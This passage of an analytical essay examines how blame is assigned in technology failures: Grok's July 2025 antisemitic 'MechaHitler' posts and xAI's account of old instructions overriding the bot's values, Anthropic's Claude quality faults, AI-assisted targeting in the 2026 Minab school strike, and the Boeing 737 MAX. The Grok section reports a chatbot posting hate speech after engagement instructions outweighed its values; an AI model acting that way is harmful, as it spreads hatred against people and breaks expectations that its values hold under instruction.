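On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting. Within days, the public had heard explanations involving users, instructions and training. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). He later blamed a "system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reported. An early company statement mentioned updating the model where its training could be improved.

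xAI gave its full explanation late on 11 July. It said the root cause was a change to code "upstream" of the bot, which was "independent of the underlying language model". The change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off the following afternoon. During that time, obsolete code added a set of old instructions to the ones that Grok received along with users' posts.

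To find out which of these mattered, xAI ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of an input to see what difference each part makes. It named three instructions:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

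According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. xAI deleted the added instructions, then simulated the threads that had triggered the problem to confirm it was gone.

That is a sensible way to apply the but-for test. If Grok gave hateful replies to the same threads with the instructions and ordinary ones without them, the instructions were a cause. But xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders don't know how often Grok gave hateful replies in either condition. xAI also said it tests the bot's behaviour before releasing changes, but did not say whether it had skipped those tests this time or Grok had passed them.

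### Whether the model was uninvolved

Anthropic's faults were integration faults, and two of them damaged answers regardless of what Claude had learned. If engineers had run another company's model on the same servers, the compiler fault could have discarded its best token too. Customers can also use the same Claude models through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and neither the corrupted output nor the compiler fault affected those platforms. Misrouting affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud, compared with 16 per cent at the peak on Anthropic's own platform. The same models did better with different serving software, which is strong evidence that the models did not cause the bad answers.

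Instructions, by contrast, affect the output only through the model's response to them. None of the three lines xAI named mentions Jews or Hitler, and a company could plausibly tell a customer-service bot to be engaging and match the customer's tone. For those lines to lead to praise of Hitler, the model had to be able to write such praise and had to treat it as a suitable reply.

xAI's ablations kept the model the same and varied the instructions. To find out whether the model mattered, xAI would have needed to keep the instructions the same and vary the model, for example by giving the three lines and the same threads to five other chatbots. If all five had praised Hitler, the instructions would deserve most of the blame. If only Grok had, the model would clearly have been a cause as well. xAI did not report a test of that kind.

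xAI's claim is fair if it means only that the change happened outside the model. Engineers who need a quick fix are right to start with the most recent change, and deleting a few lines is much faster than retraining. But that change was not the only cause. By xAI's own account, a request to be engaging was enough to make Grok ignore its core values, which suggests that its training had not made those values very robust. A different careless instruction could have had a similar effect.

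Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training would be a more likely explanation than a system prompt. But Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* appeared before xAI's full explanation, and Messing was discussing a different instruction. He also said that he would try to prevent hateful replies in the later stages of training, or at least run a separate program to detect them. Such a filter might have stopped the posts whatever their cause. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated problems to both its training material and its instructions.

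There is good evidence that instructions alone can change Grok's answers a great deal. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using system prompts from different dates. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. A version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion, so the effect of an instruction depended on what the model had learned about the subject. The reporters did not test the threads from 8 July, so their results do not explain why Grok praised Hitler.

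People can also blame the model too readily. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) warns that users may mistake behaviour caused by a hidden system prompt for a trait of the model. If xAI had explicitly told Grok to praise Hitler, it would make little sense to blame the model for obeying, at least compared with whoever wrote the instruction. The further an output goes beyond what the instruction asked for, the more other causes are needed to explain it. In Grok's case, the extremist posts in the threads were one of those causes, although they cannot explain the unprovoked replies.

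Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that Microsoft's chatbot Tay praised Hitler in 2016, within a day of its release, after users had baited it. This kind of event can evidently happen without xAI's three lines, but Grok might still have behaved normally on 8 July if nobody had changed the upstream code.

### An instruction that made Claude worse

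Anthropic also had trouble with an instruction in 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which it published that April, traced about six weeks of complaints to three changes in its products. The changes did not affect the models' developer interface.

One change was a new line in Claude Code's system prompt that set limits of 25 words between actions and 100 in final responses, unless a task needed more. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The line passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, and found that the new line had lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 per cent for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

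This makes it easier to believe that xAI did not foresee what its instructions would do. It does not support the claim that the model was uninvolved, because Anthropic wrote its instruction to correct a trait of one model and then found that the instruction affected how well the models coded. A program that cut off every response at 100 words would have acted the same way on any model's text, but the effect of a request for brevity depends on what the model leaves out.

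Another of the changes had a bug that repeatedly cleared Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic meant to clear it once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept clearing it on every later turn. Claude therefore continued tasks without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness and repetition, which they could easily have mistaken for signs of a less intelligent model.

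The remaining change was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking had made the program appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting. It reversed the decision on 7 April after complaints. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and changing a default setting does not alter the trained model. But the company knowingly accepted somewhat worse answers for its customers in order to make the product faster. This part of the decline therefore came from a human decision rather than a model failure or a software fault, and users who suspected such a decision were partly right. Some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, according to Fortune (2026).

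As in 2025, Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Some of its staff had also been using versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's thinking hid the bug in most sessions. The company promised to have more staff use the exact public version.

### What outsiders could check

In late August 2025, while the faults were still active, users could have sent the same few hundred prompts to Claude through Anthropic and through Amazon and compared the quality of the answers. A difference would have suggested that the model was not the cause, though it would not have identified the fault. Users could also have recorded any Thai characters that appeared in English answers.

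The compiler fault is the easiest of the three to confirm afterwards, because Anthropic published a short program that reproduces it and shared the program with the compiler's engineers. Running the program can show that the bug existed, but not how many answers it spoiled. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. Outsiders have to rely on the company's figures for the share of misrouted requests.

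Outsiders also have reason to doubt the word "alone" in Anthropic's conclusion that users' problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". For most of August, over 99 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, and Anthropic admitted that it had struggled to tell the early complaints from ordinary ones. Some of those early complaints were probably about bad answers from a model that was working normally.

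For Grok, the obvious place to look was the system prompts that xAI had been publishing on GitHub, a site for sharing code, since May 2025. xAI started publishing them after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. Of the eight companies in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their main chatbots.

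But Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the "tell it like it is" line did not appear in the published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended automating this. Another line from the same obsolete set, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", had been public since 16 May, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. This supports xAI's claim that the set contained old instructions, but not its claim about which ones did the damage. If xAI's account is right, the published prompts could not have revealed the cause at the time, because separate code was adding text that xAI did not mean to send to the model.

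People who searched Grok's published prompts found another possible cause, a recent line telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line after the posts. The Decoder treats it as their cause, but xAI did not name it. The dates give xAI's account some support, since Grok had the line by 6 July and the trouble peaked on 8 July, after the upstream change. On 15 July, xAI also brought back a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers, and The Decoder mentions no second outbreak. By then, however, xAI had added other instructions, including one on 12 July never to "parrot the crap from context". The published line and the obsolete ones may also have caused the posts together.

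Nobody outside xAI can now properly reproduce the 8 July incident, because that would require the upstream code, the original threads, some of which X has deleted, and the version of the model that was running at the time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) faced a similar problem when comparing two Grok releases' answers to questions about abortion. The answers changed considerably between February and July 2026, but an outsider could not tell whether xAI had intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions. By then, the older release, Grok 3, was no longer available for further questions.

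## The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, 2026

xAI at least published an account of what had gone wrong with Grok. By late October 2026, eight months after American missiles destroyed a school in southern Iran, the US military had not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been part of the base. President Trump first blamed Iran, while critics of military AI blamed AI. In March, officials blamed old data and human error. In September, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry partly blamed an AI-based targeting system.

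Counts of the dead differ. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites Iranian state media for a toll of at least 175 people, while CNN cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults. The most careful count, described by AP, comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. Airwars spent months reviewing public sources, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and put the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Because these figures match exactly, the two counts may share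 their sources.

### Maven and Claude

Much of the early argument treated two products as one. One is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that American officers use to find, rank and assign targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map that combines data from many sources. US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, fed data into the system from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models label objects in satellite and drone pictures, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike a chosen target.

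Claude is a language model within the larger Maven system. It lets officers ask questions in ordinary English, summarises documents and looks for patterns among thousands of detections.

The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Neither newspaper quoted anyone saying that Claude had handled the school's record. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, close to the number CSIS gives for strikes planned with help from Maven as a whole.

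Claude drew suspicion partly because it was in the news. Reporters had linked it to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had also refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of it, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic challenged that label in court, its lawyers cited press reports that the Pentagon had attacked Iran with Claude's help. Those reports concerned the whole campaign, so they are weak evidence about the strike on the school.

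### Old data and human error

According to early leaks from the military's inquiry, reported by The New York Times on 11 March, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still coded the building as a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other software had caused the error, but officials told the newspaper that it was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human error of wartime. They stressed that the findings were preliminary and that they did not yet know why nobody had checked the data.

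A week later, the news site Semafor published a firmer version, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). His sources, who included former military officials, said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance. It had probably been on a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake. An internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school, which Reuters had found in Iranian business listings.

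That is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it does not show that Maven played no part, because a system can pass on an error it did not make. The officials' statement does not rule this out either, since an error that did not come from new technology could still have passed through it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written after the preliminary findings, raised this possibility. If Maven took in the DIA's old codes without checking them, it did not create the error, but it may have lent it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

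Other accounts from this period were less consistent. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says AI's role in the strike is unclear, but then describes the school as a site on "an AI-generated target list".

### The 2019 note and the bypassed warnings

Later reporting explained how the record had stayed wrong and made the human failures look worse. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

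Reviewers looked at the building several times but did not correct its record in the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

In July, three sources told CNN that the database had displayed warnings that its information was old. According to their account, summarised in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, analysts could not update every record before the war. They began with moving targets and immediate threats to American forces, and left fixed sites, including the base next to the school, for later. Senior commanders then bypassed the warnings to "speed things up". If this is right, the military hit the base on the first morning of the war even though it had treated checking the base's record as a low priority.

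The same sources said Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm staff from ten specialists to one full-time employee. Wes Bryant, who had worked at a separate Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told AP that cuts there had stopped work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. He said officials already knew the lists were out of date.

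### Maven returns to the account

On 19 September, Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the internal inquiry. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the site as an IRGC facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

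凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same findings, adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If Palantir is right about what Maven was for, the system worked as designed. It received a record that marked the site as military and recommended the site. The wrong label was a data fault, like the stale blood value in the triage case.

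Maven may still have malfunctioned in the looser sense, if officers could reasonably expect it to detect a contradiction. Combining well over a hundred data sources in one platform encourages that expectation. Satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the schoolyard, but nobody has reported whether such an image was available in Maven. Palantir would have a stronger defence if it had plainly told officers in training that a recommendation was not evidence that anyone had checked the record.

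Some outlets presented this partial finding as a complete one. The French technology site Developpez reported in its summary that excessive use of Maven had "contributed" to the strike, alongside faulty intelligence and outdated images. But its headline, which begins *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, said that Pentagon investigators had called Palantir's AI the origin of the strike.

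### The unpublished inquiry

In March, the military opened a formal investigation into how the mistake had happened, not whether American forces had made it, according to NPR (2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. Central Command was still holding them in July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* for CNN. His sources also said that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years.

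Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication of the Minab report before the 3 November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a date. By contrast, the military accepted responsibility and gave details of the operation less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

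Because of the delay, readers must rely on sources who may have interests to protect. A DIA official would have reason to stress the warnings that commanders bypassed, while a Central Command official would want to stress the DIA's bad data. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell where each one works.

### From the record to the missile

The accounts can be arranged as a chain of five steps.

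| Step | Established | Reported by anonymous sources | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database record | Satellite images show the school fenced off from the base by 2016 | The record still marked the site as military, and a 2019 note never reached it | Who should have updated the record |
| Recommendation | US forces used Maven to plan strikes in this war | Maven recommended the site for the first day, and some staff trusted it too much | How highly Maven ranked the site, and whether Claude had any part in it |
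| Vetting | US doctrine treats a check of the underlying intelligence as optional | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data, and civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Whether anyone requested the optional check |
| Human approval | US procedure requires a person to approve each target | Senior commanders approved strike lists in a hurry | Who approved this target, and what information they saw |
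| Strike | A UN mission attributes it to US cruise missiles | The military's own inquiry found US forces responsible | How many missiles hit the school |

Even the content of the record is uncertain. The New York Times' sources described a building still coded as a military target. One of The Washington Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The Post's sources thought either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff would have been responsible for keeping the record current.

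Accounts of the vetting also conflict. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional check on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti's sources described a further safeguard. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but a reviewer looking only at outdated information had little reason to notice one.

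The military has always insisted on the fourth step, human approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and nobody has produced evidence against this in the Minab case. But human approval does not settle what caused the strike, because the person who approves a strike can be relying on wrong information. For the same reason, the nurse's final decision in the triage case did not rule out a failure of the ranking model.

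The biggest gap in the chain concerns the warnings. CNN's sources said that commanders knew the data was old and went ahead, while Bloomberg's said that some staff had relied on Maven to tell them if it was. Both accounts can be true, because they may describe different people. Maven may also have displayed the target without the warning attached to its record. That would be an integration fault, and the officers who used Maven would be less to blame. If the warning did appear in Maven, misplaced trust in the software would explain much less, because someone had seen a reason for doubt and disregarded it. An investigator could find out whether it appeared by recovering what Maven displayed for the site when the commander approved it.

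The answer could also matter in law. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security considered a war crime prosecution unlikely to succeed on the facts then known, unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassified site. A warning that a record is ten years old is less specific, but Just Security did not know of even that when it made its assessment.

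### Whether it would have happened without AI

Outdated data can lead to a strike on the wrong building even when no AI is involved. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA, working from outdated maps, had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times mentioned that case in its first report on the Minab findings. But the Belgrade bombing alone does not show that Maven played no part in the Minab strike.

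More time alone might not have prevented the Minab strike. The United States had prepared for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Reviewers had passed the site's record several times since 2019, without the pressure of planning a thousand strikes in a day. Additional human checks might not have helped either if they relied on the same record. As Just Security points out, a military lawyer who reads that a building is part of a naval base has no reason to object to it as a target.

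The opposing argument is that Maven's speed and the apparent authority of its recommendations removed the checks that would have caught the mistake. According to CSIS, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have hit before Maven. In an earlier exercise, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But some of those 2,000 people presumably looked at each target, and a faster platform does not replace a person who might notice a playground at a naval facility and question the target.

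Suppose, for illustration, that a careful check of one target takes half an hour. Checking 100 targets would take 50 hours, or about four analysts on 12-hour shifts. Checking 1,000 would take 500 hours and more than 40 analysts. If software speeds up proposing targets tenfold but doesn't speed up checking them, the military needs ten times as many analysts or has to check less. The Washington Post reported in March, during the campaign, that the United States was bringing in more analysts to vet targets. The extra analysts could not have helped with the first day's strikes. CNN's sources said analysts had been unable to update every record for those strikes.

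The number of strikes may also have determined when the missiles arrived. AP reports that Iranian state media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15 that morning. The provincial governor said the school was hit at around 10:45, when teachers had already begun calling parents to collect their children. By that evening, the building would probably have been nearly empty. If the military had been able to hit only 100 sites on the first day, it might have struck the base at Minab later, and the same database mistake might have killed very few people.

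The weak point in that argument is that the base might have been among the first 100 anyway. Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, and planners can prepare an attack on a fixed site long before a war begins. The most helpful evidence would be the rank that Maven gave the site. A high rank would suggest that any method of planning would have sent missiles there that morning. If the site ranked low, that would suggest it was hit then only because the first wave was very large.

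Human decisions also weakened the checks, alongside Maven. Commanders set the pace of the opening attack, and Hegseth cut the staff who assessed the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several sources of intelligence and teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. A commander with Maven and a full team of such advisers might still have caught the error. The staff cuts and the haste could each pass the but-for test, but that would not rule out Maven as a cause.

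The faulty record is the best-supported cause, because it appears in every serious account. The claim that Maven contributed rests on Bloomberg's sources alone, though they were close to the inquiry and their account fits what Central Command has said publicly about speed. If they are right, Maven probably contributed to the deaths without creating the mistake. The base would probably have been on a target list without Maven, but it is much less certain that missiles would have hit the school while the children were inside, without anyone having rechecked the record.

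### What the databases recorded

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes a "purportedly AI-enabled targeting system" in its title as "reportedly implicated" in the strike. This wording is appropriately cautious, and the description mentions possible reliance on outdated data. But the entry lists Claude as well as Maven among the implicated systems because Claude was reportedly integrated with Maven. That reason does not meet the editors' own but-for test.

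The entry's sources make the listing stranger. In August 2026 it still cited only two reports, the Washington Post article of 11 March and a Guardian essay, and none of CNN's reporting from July. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, the essay concludes that no language model was responsible and blames outdated data combined with a fast system that adopted the wrong label.

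The automated MIT labels make stronger claims than the human editor's text, listing AI as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. According to Palantir, Maven was never meant to be able to find errors in the intelligence. The labels include no option for a system that may have relayed someone else's error.

The OECD's automated monitor has at least three entries on the strike, which attribute it to different systems. According to the March version of the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, an AI system, "reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". "Reportedly" qualifies only the system's name, so the summary states as fact that AI caused the error. Yet the entry classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that "no direct harm or incident has occurred", even though the summary directly above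 gave between 165 and 180 civilian deaths.

The contradiction arose because the monitor had grouped the strike with news about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Of six Italian articles on the page, three had the label "hazard", two counted as background information, and only one, about the strike, had the label "incident". The monitor gave the whole event the most common label, "hazard". The explanation printed for the event is the same text that the monitor had attached to an article about Anthropic's lawsuit.

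OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* concerns Maven and classifies the event as an incident in which the system "directly contributed" to a lethal strike on civilians. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, attributes the mistaken attack partly to Maven's "algorithmic recommendations". That is close to what Bloomberg's sources said six months later, but the evidence available in March could not yet support it, and officials had called new technology an unlikely cause two days earlier.

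The OECD had not revised the entry on Maven's "direct" contribution by November. Three entries cover the same event, so counting entries would overstate the number of events. Counting only incidents would leave out the entry that blamed Claude most directly.

### Changes to targeting since the strike

The Pentagon committed to Maven before its investigators had reported. On 9 March, nine days after the strike, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the cornerstone of the military's command system. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform. These decisions continued an existing policy, so they don't show what officials thought had gone wrong at Minab.

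Proposals to use AI to check intelligence respond more directly to the strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative for AI agents that The Decoder describes as a move in that direction. Using AI this way fits the view that old data was the main problem, as well as Albergotti's argument that AI could have found the school, which had been online for years.

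Unlike the reviews that failed, such a check would draw on information from outside the military's database, so it could reveal that the label was wrong. But if officers already trusted Maven too much, they might assume that somebody had verified any target the check didn't flag. A school missing from public maps would then look safer to attack than it would have without the check.

People who blame speed would want other changes, such as compulsory vetting, more civilian-harm specialists or a limit on how many targets a commander can approve in a day. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*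 (2026), objects that no rule obliges the Pentagon, after grave harm to civilians, to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

CNN reported that the database already displayed warnings and that commanders bypassed them, which is the most practical reason to doubt that better software will be enough. A more selective check might work better, because an officer can more easily hold back 50 suspicious targets out of 1,000 than every target with an old record. It would still depend on a commander willing to strike 950 targets on the first day instead of 1,000.

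## What wrong attribution does to learning and accountability

It is usually hard to show that blaming the wrong thing led to further harm, because the same fault seldom kills people twice in quick succession. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented exception. A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

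The software was conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers and had not learned from data, so these were not AI incidents. But people argued over whether to blame the machine or the people in charge of it, much as they did after the Tempe crash, and a second crash then tested the answer they had reached after the first.

### One sensor and a four-second assumption

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold.

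The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS would push the nose down even when the aircraft was climbing normally. Each push could last up to ten seconds, and another could begin five seconds after the pilot corrected the last. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading was a data fault, and the pilots fought more than 20 of these pushes.

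Boeing relied on the crew as its safeguard, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the NTSB found that this assumption did not account for the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off, including a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall. A doctoral study cited in the report concluded that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

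Some Boeing staff had discussed these weaknesses in June 2016. One asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another described a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations, but did not think it was a safety issue. Boeing had also intended every MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the warning worked on less than a fifth of the fleet. Boeing knew this from August 2017 and planned to fix the error in 2020.

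### Between the two crashes

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued an emergency directive the next day. Both told pilots to use an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser, and neither mentioned MCAS. An FAA manager had removed the name from a draft. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that the name might have confused pilots in an emergency because it wasn't in their manuals.

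Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would take longer to diagnose it. She also thought the FAA should have required training. Most MAX pilots learned that MCAS existed only when Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November, after many airlines had asked for information.

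Boeing publicly drew attention to Lion Air's maintenance and to whether the crew had followed the checklist. It had some reason to, because another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before and, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing and the FAA were both too quick to blame the pilots. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often closer to a prosecutor's than an investigator's, but it quotes the bulletin, the directive and Boeing's emails at length.

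The directive complicates the charge of misattribution because it correctly described how one false reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and a possible "impact with terrain". The FAA therefore knew within nine days that the software was involved, but it mistakenly expected that pilots with a checklist could reliably contain the fault.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was could lead to as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 followed the directive and responded in time. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software change. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, disclosed the estimate at a hearing a year later.

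Such an estimate depends heavily on how often crews are assumed to fail. If ten crews in 100 failed instead of one, the same number of sensor faults would cause 150 crashes. The FAA had little evidence for its figure of one in 100. Investigators knew of only two crews who had faced the fault on passenger flights, and one of them had crashed. Neither crew had the directive, but it would have had to cut the failure rate from one in two to one in 100 to match the FAA's assumption.

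### Whether blaming pilots delayed the repair

There is little evidence that wrong attribution delayed Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX software. The company began work on them soon after the first crash, and on 11 March 2019, the day after the second, the FAA said it expected to require the changes by April.

There is better evidence that trust in pilots delayed the grounding. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. If it had done so in December 2018, the Ethiopian flight would not have taken off in that aircraft. The December estimate was a natural time to ground the MAX, but it was based on crews keeping the risk tolerable in the meantime.

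But other explanations also fit, and nobody can say how much each mattered. The FAA did not begin its first detailed review of MCAS until January 2019, partly because Boeing had given some agency officials an incomplete description of the system. Officials may also have hesitated to ground a best-selling aircraft after one crash, whatever they thought of the pilots.

Boeing's position on training was also hard to reconcile with its view of the pilots. In January 2019, it proposed giving pilots only the lowest level of training on MCAS, which meant reading about it. If the Lion Air crew's response had been the main problem, other crews would have needed more training than that. The FAA required simulator training when it cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

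### What the final reports named

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their October 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. World of Aviation (2019) reprinted their definition of a contributing factor, which covers actions, omissions, events and conditions. The definition follows an international standard, under which a factor contributes if removing it would have made the accident less likely or less severe. This is easier to satisfy than the but-for test, because a factor can contribute even if the crash would probably have happened without it.

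| Area | Contributing factors in the Lion Air report |
|---|---|
| Design and certification | Wrong assumptions about pilots' responses; approval of a single-sensor design on the basis of those assumptions; the reliance on one sensor itself; the missing warning that the sensors disagreed |
| Information for pilots | No guidance on MCAS in manuals or training |
| Maintenance and records | A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor; no proof that anyone tested it properly after installation; the previous crew's incomplete log entry |
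| Crew on the day | Poor handling of repeated activations, many alerts and radio calls |

Boeing and its critics could both find support in this list. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) says that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the disaster would not have happened without other factors. *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Associated Press, 2019) likewise mentions design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reported that Boeing's planned changes covered the sensors' data, the manuals and pilot training. If investigators had blamed only the miscalibrated sensor, the obvious fix would have been a better check in one workshop, and MCAS would still have been able to act on the next bad reading.

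The NTSB believes that the next false reading, on the Ethiopian aircraft, occurred because something, most likely a bird, knocked the vane off the sensor. Ethiopia's investigators instead attributed it to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, so on either account a workshop was probably not involved. The NTSB complained that the investigators had left its evidence out of their final report, published in December 2022.

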